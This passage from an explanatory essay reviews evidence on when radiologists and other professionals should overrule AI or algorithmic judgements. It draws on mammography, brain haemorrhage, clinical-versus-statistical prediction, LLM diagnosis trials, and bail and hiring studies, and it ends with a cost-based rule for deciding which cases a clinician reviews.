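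We would expect both results if readers need more convincing to accept a mark from an AI than one from a colleague. Such readers would reject more of the AI's marks, both correct and incorrect, without necessarily being better at telling them apart. The readers also judged some kinds of mark better than others, rejecting 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those about benign masses.

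Prejudice against AI can't fully explain the 13 dismissals, because six of them happened when the reader did not know who had made the first reading. The dismissed cancers were mostly small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and some of the AI's boxes fitted them poorly. The readers had no earlier mammograms, and more than a third of the women had cancer, so the rates would differ in ordinary screening.

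Live screening in Sweden points the same way. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram, and a consensus discussion settled the cases that any of them had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results by who had raised the flag:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
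|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

Radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman when the flag came from a single colleague as when it came from the AI. Yet about 1.0% of the AI's flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.5% of the single radiologist's (multiplying the two columns). If the radiologists had applied the same standard to both, they would probably have recalled more of the women the AI flagged, or fewer of those a single colleague flagged.

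The panels' low recall rate and high yield don't prove that they dismissed too many AI flags. The AI may have flagged a few obvious cancers and many obvious false alarms, in which case good judgement would produce the same pattern. The researchers planned to check for interval cancers among the women whose flags the panels dismissed, once enough time had passed.

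## When the clinician is right and the AI is wrong

A breast screening service may wait years to find out whether a panel was right to dismiss an AI flag. Bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage, or ICH) is easier to judge, because experts can usually see it on the CT scan itself. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared AI readings with radiologists' reports on 3,409 brain scans from Moscow. The radiologists were much more accurate, so the study is some of the best evidence for letting clinicians overrule an AI.

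### Brain haemorrhages in Moscow

Between April 2022 and December 2024, three commercial AI products analysed brain scans from 67 hospitals and similar institutions during ordinary care. Every month the researchers randomly sampled 80 scans for each product in use, and two experts decided which showed a haemorrhage. In total, 1,101 did. The AI had a sensitivity of 95.91% and a specificity of 87.35%, compared with 98.91% and 99.83% for the radiologists' reports.

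The AI missed 45 haemorrhages, and the radiologists reported all 45. The radiologists missed 12, and the AI had flagged all 12. The published counts also show who was right in each of the 354 disagreements:

| Reference standard | Radiologist right, AI wrong | AI right, radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 45 | 12 |
| No haemorrhage | 293 | 4 |
| All scans | 338 | 16 |

In the notation used earlier, the net effect of letting the radiologists make the final decision is 33 + 289*w*, which is a benefit whatever weight a false alarm gets.

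In their first study, the prostate radiologists overrode 35% of the AI's wrong readings and 20% of its correct ones. The Moscow radiologists disagreed with all 338 of the AI's wrong readings and about 0.5% of its correct ones.

A different threshold would not have made the AI perform as well as the radiologists. The three products had AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.94, and a system would need an AUC of at least 0.98 to match these radiologists at even one threshold.

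### Had the radiologists seen the AI reading?

The AI's marks arrived with the scan, and radiologists could look at them or ignore them before finishing the report. Khoruzhaya and colleagues don't report how often radiologists looked at the marks.

The study therefore compares the AI alone with radiologists who may have had its help, and it can't show how accurate they would have been without it. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite another study from routine care in which radiologists' accuracy was 99.2% with AI and 99.5% without it.

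As in the Budapest study, some of the 354 disagreements were probably not overrides. Khoruzhaya and colleagues write that the radiologists who missed the 12 haemorrhages had not used the AI reading. But a radiologist who looked at the AI's mark and dismissed it would have left the same record. A hospital would need to know which happened, because getting radiologists to look at the AI's marks requires a different remedy from getting them to take the marks seriously.

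The reference standard is a bigger worry. The two experts who set it saw the radiologists' reports and the AI readings, along with the patients' clinical information and earlier scans, and may have been inclined to side with their colleagues. For the AI to have missed no more haemorrhages than the radiologists did, the experts would have had to be wrong about 33 of the 293 scans where they rejected an AI alarm. That seems unlikely but not absurd, since many of the disputed bleeds were tiny. For the radiologists to have been no more accurate overall than the AI, the experts would have had to be wrong in about 160 of the 338 disagreements they decided in the radiologists' favour, which is very hard to believe.

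Khoruzhaya and colleagues found no haemorrhage that both the AI and the radiologists had missed, and they emphasise this as a sign that the two make mistakes for different reasons. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each side missed so few cases that completely unrelated errors would overlap in only about half a case on average, so finding no overlap is unsurprising. Experts who started from two negative readings might also have overlooked a small bleed that both had missed.

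Accepting every AI alarm would have caught the 12 missed haemorrhages but also produced 293 false alarms. Khoruzhaya and colleagues instead want radiologists to check the AI's positive readings, perhaps at the end of a shift. About one in 25 of the alarms that the radiologists had not reported was a real haemorrhage, and the condition is so dangerous that a second look at the scans seems worth the time.

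### Following a wrong AI

The Moscow radiologists showed no sign of being misled by the AI. Other radiologists have been, in experiments that set out to mislead them.

In an early experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The researchers chose a category to show beside each mammogram and presented it as the suggestion of a new AI system. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

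The last column below is a calculation that combines the two before it, given that 28 of the 40 suggestions were correct.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Copying the AI every time | 100% | 0% | 70% |

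RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, resisted the AI's wrong advice about twice as often as the others did. They still misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong.

All three groups of radiologists in this experiment gave the wrong category about a fifth of the time when the AI had suggested the correct one. People usually cite the experiment as proof that radiologists trust AI too much, but the inexperienced radiologists would have scored higher by copying the AI every time, even though it was wrong 30% of the time. They rejected good advice too readily, as well as being too easily led by bad advice.

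It is hard to tell from this experiment how large the effect would be in a hospital. The radiologists had the AI's advice throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have got wrong without it. The run of 10 correct suggestions was meant to build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also cautions that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system, not a product in use. And a wrong BI-RADS category doesn't always change the woman's care, since "normal" and "benign" usually lead to the same decision.

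A newer experiment, led by Milan breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane and published in *European Radiology*, deals with some of these problems. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the results. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then again with AI at least a month later. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but believable.

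When the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation first, they followed the altered recommendations in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they answered before seeing it, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The second figure is stronger evidence that the AI caused the mistakes, because a radiologist who saw the AI's recommendation first might have made the same mistake alone. Heat maps showing which parts of the scan influenced the AI's output roughly halved both figures.

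The least experienced radiologists followed the altered recommendations 41.7% of the time (25 readings) when they saw them first, and the most experienced 30.0% (18 readings). Each group had only two radiologists, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the 2023 experiment.

These radiologists gave up correct answers far more often than those in the prostate study, who switched to a wrong AI answer in only eight of the 72 cases where they had started out right. The type of question may explain much of the difference. Moving one step on a graded scale is a smaller change than switching between "yes" and "no", as the prostate radiologists had to do.

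### When the AI stays silent

An AI can also mislead a radiologist by marking nothing. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product using its real mistakes. Ten NHS mammogram readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these without AI and 39% with it, or four or five fewer of the 14. With AI, readers also fixed their eyes on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it.

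The obvious explanation for the missed cancers is that readers took the lack of a mark as an all-clear, but this doesn't easily account for another result from the same experiment. On 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. If they had been following the AI, it would have fallen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did when they saw three AI marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. Or the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain some of the missed cancers. The experiment can't settle this because it had no group that read the cases twice without AI.

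The researchers advise AI companies to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also advise against adding more marks, because readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over cases with none. Lowering the threshold produces more marks, so a company would need a better AI to follow both pieces of advice.

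More generally, anyone who uses AI advice at all will do worse on the cases where it is wrong, so an experiment that tests only those cases can make sensible use of the AI look like automation bias. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in 20. A reader who knows this should be less suspicious of cancer when the AI marks nothing. Over many patients that will make her more accurate, but it will make her less accurate on the cancers the AI missed. If a researcher tests her only on those cancers, she will appear to have automation bias, even though she gave the AI's readings the right weight.

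If clinicians are less accurate when the AI is wrong, that doesn't by itself show that they trust it too much. The loss has to be weighed against what they gain when the AI is right, which can be larger. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used mammograms from 75 women with cancer and 75 without, radiologists' average AUC was higher with AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a similar mix of gains and losses in pathology, where 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice led them to overturn correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

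This also explains how the same radiologists can give an AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it. In the chest X-ray experiment, they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading, yet their error rose sharply when the AI's probability estimate was badly wrong.

### Computer-aided detection

Mammography has a precedent in computer-aided detection (CAD), earlier software that marked places on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the FDA approved CAD in 1998, the US public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms.

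Early tests had looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, the share of cancers they identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. In screening, where almost everyone is healthy, the same rise would mean about 70 more unnecessary recalls per 1,000 women. The software also marked 73 of the 89 normal mammograms, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

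Results from ordinary practice were worse. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied American clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. A 2011 study found more recalls with CAD, no gain in sensitivity and no sign that it caught invasive cancers at an earlier stage. By 2015, most American clinics had been paying for the software for years, and Lehman and colleagues also found no benefit.

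Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD could do harm when it failed to mark a cancer, because readers then became more likely to miss it. Much the same happened with the NHS readers two decades later.

Pesapane blames both the CAD software and the way radiologists read alongside it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he argues that the conditions for repeating the mistake are in place. Current AI is much better than CAD was, and several of the live screening studies described earlier found extra cancers, so it need not have the same result. But regulators and insurers accepted CAD long before anyone knew what it did in practice, which is a good reason not to rely on laboratory tests.

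### Why more trust is a poor general remedy

When radiologists reject too many correct AI readings, telling them to trust the AI more reduces beneficial overrides along with harmful ones. They don't know which readings are correct, so the instruction makes them less willing to disagree with any of them.

In the invented example below, an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. Two clinicians review its readings, and each overrides it half as often after being told to trust it more.

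| Clinician | Beneficial overrides | Harmful overrides | Correct decisions gained over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 60 | 36 | +24 |
| A, after | 30 | 18 | +12 |
| B, before | 40 | 72 | −32 |
| B, after | 20 | 36 | −16 |

The advice helps Clinician B, who would do even better by never overriding the AI, but it harms Clinician A, whose overrides were helping. A warning about automation bias would instead make both clinicians override more often, and B's performance would get worse. A hospital needs to know which kind of clinician it mostly employs before giving either message.

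The table assumes that clinicians give up beneficial and harmful overrides in equal proportion. They might instead give up the ones they feel least sure about. If Clinician A dropped 26 harmful overrides and only 10 beneficial ones, her gain would rise from 24 to 40. That depends on how well her confidence predicts whether she is right, which varies a lot among radiologists.

Experience also matters when clinicians disagree with the AI. In the cancer-heavy test set that Goh and colleagues used, consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI, final-year trainees in 37% and more junior trainees in 33%, though these disagreements may not have been overrides. On those figures, the juniors have the most to gain from deferring to the AI. But they are also the most easily misled when it is wrong, and a junior who always defers will get little practice at noticing its errors.

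A better idea of when the AI is likely to be wrong would help both clinicians drop harmful overrides and keep the beneficial ones.

### Where the AI is most likely to be wrong

The evidence is best for particular body parts and kinds of abnormality. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed studies of AI on X-rays. The AI did well on hips and limbs. It did worst on spinal fractures, including those in the neck, where its sensitivity was lower than that of senior radiologists. On ribs, it sometimes found more fractures but raised more false alarms. Even on hips, it is still weak at detecting fractures that have barely moved the bone.

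In Moscow, three quarters of the haemorrhages that the AI missed were subarachnoid, in the narrow space around the brain. Many were small and close to bone. Most of the haemorrhages that the radiologists missed were also small, so small bleeds need care whether a radiologist or the AI reads the scan.

Unusual anatomy is a common cause of false alarms. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes left by surgery caused 23.6% of an AI's false haemorrhage alarms, image artefacts 19.7% and tumours 15.3%. A radiologist who knows that the patient had brain surgery last week can easily dismiss an alarm caused by the surgery. Tumours are more troubling, because a clinician who rightly cancels the haemorrhage alarm but looks no further has missed something serious. Software built only to find bleeding can also be right that there is none while the patient has another condition that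 needs treatment.

Moving an AI to a new hospital or scanner can also change its accuracy. Pesapane recommends asking which population and whose equipment the training images came from, and warns that a system's accuracy can decline unnoticed after installation. In the London screening services, a threshold based on older data produced far too many recalls. Earlier studies from the Moscow programme found that AI accuracy on chest X-rays and brain scans fell when hospitals moved from testing on stored images to live use. But one of the three haemorrhage products became more specific the longer it ran, and the other two showed no clear trend. These findings don't isolate the effect of a new scanner, because patients, settings and software versions often change at the same time.

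AI is probably less accurate on rare diseases because developers have few examples to train it on. Researchers also have few examples to test it on, so evidence is limited, but Pauling and colleagues did test a fracture AI on children with osteogenesis imperfecta. The AI was less accurate than the radiologists working without it, yet the radiologists were more accurate still with its help. Its weakness on these unusual patients was therefore a good reason to let the radiologists overrule it, but not to switch it off.

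## Whether the same thing happens outside scan reading

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before software could read a scan. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinical prediction, in which an expert uses judgment to weigh the facts about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines those facts the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would complete a training course or break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them.

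In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly found the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies on human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experts did relatively worse in studies that included interviews, which counts against the view that meeting the person gives the expert an advantage.

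Most of these studies compared an expert with a formula but didn't test what happens when the expert can overrule it. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989), describes a study from the 1980s that did. Clinicians used the results of intelligence tests to judge whether patients had a progressive brain disease. A formula was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without the formula's answer and 75% with it. For inexperienced clinicians, the figures were 63% and 68%. Both groups improved when they saw the formula's answer, but they would have done better still by always copying it. The prostate radiologists showed the same pattern some 40 years later.

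The older literature applies only partly to scans. Most of it concerns forecasts of behaviour, where nobody can be very accurate because much of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet. A haemorrhage is already there on the scan, and a trained reader can often identify it definitively. The Moscow radiologists were right about more than 99% of brain scans, while none of the people forecasting parole violations were as accurate.

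### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for the injury, which almost settles the question, and people are unlikely to be mistaken about a broken leg.

The argument is sound, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that experts who are free to make such exceptions make too many of them. An invented example shows how this can happen even to an expert with real insight. A formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 800 of 1,000 cases. The expert spots ten broken legs among the 200 errors and corrects them all. She also overrules the formula in 100 other cases because they seem unusual. The formula is wrong in 40 of those, twice its normal error rate,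 so her hunches do help identify errors. But overruling it also makes 60 correct answers wrong. Over all 1,000 cases, she gets ten fewer right than the formula alone, whereas correcting only the broken legs would have given her ten more than the formula.

Overruling the formula is worthwhile only when something about the case makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right, assuming both kinds of error matter equally. If the formula is right 80% of the time, that takes strong evidence. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and an expert who never learns how the exceptions turned out can't tell which kinds of oddity matter. Dawes and colleagues thought experts might beat the formulas if they overruled them more sparingly, but nobody had tested this properly at the time.

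Some of the reasons clinicians give for dismissing AI alarms are close to a broken leg, such as recent brain surgery that wasn't included in the software's input. Another common reason, that the marked area looks benign, is weaker because the AI analysed the same area and flagged it. The clinician may still be right, but that would be because she read the image better than the AI did.

### Hundreds of experiments on people with AI

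*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) provides the broadest modern evidence. The meta-analysis covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

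The results are in standard deviations, which allow comparison across tasks scored in different ways. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is a little harsh on people with AI, because when the two scores are close, luck helps decide which one counts as better.

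The average hides a sharp split:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (chance could explain this) |

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

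A simpler mechanism could produce much of the same split. People who start from their own answer and accept some of the AI's good advice do somewhat better than they would alone. They then outperform the AI if they were already better than it, but still do worse than the AI if they started far below it.

The studies of scans show a similar pattern. Radiologists reading X-rays of children with brittle bones were more accurate than the AI, and more accurate still with its help, in almost the same proportions as in the bird experiment. In the prostate study, the AI performed better than the radiologists, and giving them the final decision made the results worse. Reading a scan for disease is also mostly a choice between set options, and combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on that type of task.

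*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the overall loss in the 2024 result disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant people were learning to use AI, or researchers were designing better experiments.

A newer analysis makes the optimistic reading harder to support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, which produces text or images, and almost none of the studies overlap with the earlier ones. By October 2026 the analysis included 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, people or AI. Leaving out outlying experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

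The encouraging part of the earlier finding was less clear this time. Working with AI improved people's results by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. A hospital whose radiologists outperform its AI therefore shouldn't assume that showing them the AI's readings will help.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included results for the AI working alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether the reverse is true. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital. AI agents did the searching and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks, so the data may contain unnoticed errors.

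### Would people do better if they could learn?

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included a condition in which they did.

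Without that feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.17, while with it they did better by 0.12. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. An explanation may be useful only to someone who can check, over many cases, whether similar explanations tend to come with correct answers.

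The evidence is suggestive at best, because neither gain is clearly different from zero and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. The studies that provided feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, if people improve by learning the answer to each case, that would explain why months of ordinary work with an AI need not make them better at overruling it. A radiologist who dismisses a fracture alert may hear within days if the patient comes back in pain, but one who dismisses a mark on a mammogram may wait three years to learn the outcome, or never learn it. The prostate radiologists saw a summary of their accuracy instead of the answer to each case, so their disappointing second-round results don't show whether case-by-case feedback helps.

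### Physicians and language models

Of the tasks studied in randomised trials, diagnosis from a written case is the most similar to scan reading. The AI in these trials is a large language model, software that answers written questions in ordinary prose.

The discussion started with a trial in late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and all could use their normal reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

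The trial doesn't show that doctors rejected correct advice, although people often cite it as evidence that they did. The 92% came from giving the AI the full case with a prompt the researchers had refined in advance. The physicians typed whatever questions they liked, and may have received worse answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test whether poor prompting, attachment to a first impression or dismissal of good suggestions was the cause. Overrides are much easier to count in scan reading, because the AI gives every radiologist the same output for the same image.

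Later trials found larger benefits:

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Pakistan, 2024–25 | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
| Joint workflow, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Joint workflow, clinician's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 90% |

The scores measure different things in different trials, so they are comparable only along each row.

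In the Pakistani trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed the study after 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those given the model scored about 28 percentage points higher than those without it, a far larger gain than in the American trial. Training is one possible reason, but both groups were trained, so the trial can't show how much it contributed. The physicians without the model also scored far lower than the Americans had, which left more room to improve.

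Even these physicians scored 11.5 points below the model alone. But according to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose staff led the study, physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which tended to involve warning signs of serious illness and contextual factors. Some of that 31% must be luck, since scores vary from case to case. If the rest reflects a real advantage, these are the kinds of cases where it helps to have a physician make the final decision.

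The last two rows of the table come from *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians and a purpose-built system. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then commented on where the two opinions agreed and differed. This is closer to showing a radiologist an AI reading, because every clinician received the AI's assessment without having to ask questions to get it. Both versions scored 7 to 10 points higher than ordinary reference sources. Both scored lower than the AI alone, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

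Treatment decisions may be different. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided what to do next for patients whose cases had no single right answer. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so their involvement did not clearly help or hurt.

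None of these trials tested what happens when the model is wrong. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, did so with 13 Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random half or so, an assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. (One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and doctors in the comparison group couldn't look anything up.)

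The assistant also ran during the other consultations, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Doctors who saw the suggestion would probably have made most of these errors on their own, but without the 38.8% figure, all of them would have looked like blind trust in the AI. The 17-point difference could be automation bias or chance (p = 0.09).

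The models in all these trials are old by now, and the gap between AI and physicians has probably widened since. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the company's study in *Science*. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study didn't measure what physicians do when they see the AI's answer and can reject it, so it is no evidence about overrides. But physicians that much less accurate than the AI would have to override it very selectively to improve on its results.

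People may still have something to add when an AI is much more accurate than they are. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, on over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined the two were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. The physicians' knowledge was therefore useful when a fixed procedure combined the diagnoses. In the trials, one person decides how much of the AI's answer to accept, and that step may be the problem. Meehl's literature also suggested that experts are good at noticing relevant facts and less good at weighing them.

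### Managers, judges and child-welfare staff

Laboratory participants have little at stake, and people might overrule an algorithm more wisely in their own jobs. Economists have tested this in hiring and bail decisions.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs with high turnover. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. After the test was introduced, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available had employees who left sooner.

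Those managers might have had worse applicants, or accepted shorter stays in exchange for better workers. Hoffman and colleagues checked both possibilities. They compared managers with similar pools of applicants, and found that green applicants whom a manager had passed over and hired later tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Where they had data on output, they saw no sign that the exceptions were more productive. Meeting the applicants gave managers information the test lacked, but on average their exceptions did not lead to better hires.

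Bail judges did little better in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct, and judges could overrule its recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to overrule at random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

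An average over all the judges would have hidden that 10%, just as an average over radiologists can hide the few whose overrides help. Finding them requires a record of each person's overrides and their outcomes, because nothing else about a confident judge shows whether their overrides help.

Bail also provides a counterexample. Ben-Michael and colleagues used their method, described earlier, to compare judges, an algorithm and the two together in a randomised trial in Wisconsin. The algorithm was a simple points score. Showing it to judges did not make their decisions more accurate, and decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judges' own. Overruling an algorithm is a mistake only if the algorithm is good enough, so whether judges should do it can vary between courts.

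In the last case, staff on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a score from 1 to 20, which predicts the risk to the child, to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault, discovered after the county introduced the tool, had miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and checked what staff had done.

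Staff paid attention to the tool, since their decisions changed after it was introduced. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even among the highest scores, which they needed a supervisor's approval to override. They could look up a family's records themselves, and apparently hesitated when the score didn't fit what they found.

"Wrong" here means different from what the algorithm would have produced with the right inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not show that the children were safer, or that staff could recognise when a correctly calculated score was a bad forecast. Most of the managers and judges lacked that second skill. Catching a malfunction is easier, and a person can do it without forecasting better than the algorithm, provided they look at the case itself and have the authority to act on what they see. A hospital whose AI outperforms its radiologists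 could still need them to catch malfunctions, as the London screening services found when a badly set threshold more than doubled the number of women flagged for recall.

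## Deciding which cases need a clinician

A hospital can write a rule that uses the AI's output to assign each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who sees the AI reading. Researchers call this delegation. For example, if radiologists mostly do harm when the AI rates a scan as normal with high confidence, and mostly help when its confidence is low, the hospital can involve them only in the low-confidence cases.

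### Putting a price on each option

Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray experiment to work out such a rule. They estimated, at each level of the AI's probability, how much error to expect from each of the three options. They then chose the option with the lowest total cost:

Total cost = *m* × error + time cost

Here *m* is the cost of a missed diagnosis in dollars. Error is the expected harm per case, measured in missed diagnoses, with a false alarm counting as a fraction of a miss. Judging by their follow-up decisions, the radiologists typically considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss. A radiologist's reading costs $10, roughly what the team paid, with or without the AI's help, and an AI reading costs nothing.

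Suppose a radiologist's reading prevents one missed diagnosis in every 20 cases, lowering the error by 0.05. At $10 a reading, the hospital pays $200 for each missed diagnosis it avoids, so the reading is worth its cost if *m*, the value of avoiding one missed diagnosis, is above $200.

The errors in the next table are invented, and *m* is $1,000.

| AI's probability | Error, AI alone | Error, clinician alone | Error, clinician with AI | Cheapest option |
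|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | AI alone ($50) |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Clinician alone ($260) |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Clinician with AI ($40) |

If the AI's probabilities are accurate, its expected error can be calculated from them. When the AI gives a 5% probability of disease, the better call is negative, which misses five patients in 100, or 0.05 misses per patient. At 40%, the better call is positive, which is wrong for 60 patients in 100. If each false positive counts as half a miss, that is equivalent to 0.30 misses per patient.

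If *m* were $100, the AI alone would be cheapest in every row. A clinician becomes worthwhile once *m* reaches $200 in the 40% row and $500 in the 90% row. In the 5% row a clinician is never worthwhile, because the hospital would be paying for a review that adds errors.

### What the radiologists' behaviour implies

Agarwal and colleagues report that, for airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Radiologists take on more cases as that cost rises, but never more than about 51%. In the remaining cases the AI alone made the fewest errors, so no value of *m* would justify using a radiologist. Most of the cases sent to a radiologist went to one who couldn't see the AI reading.

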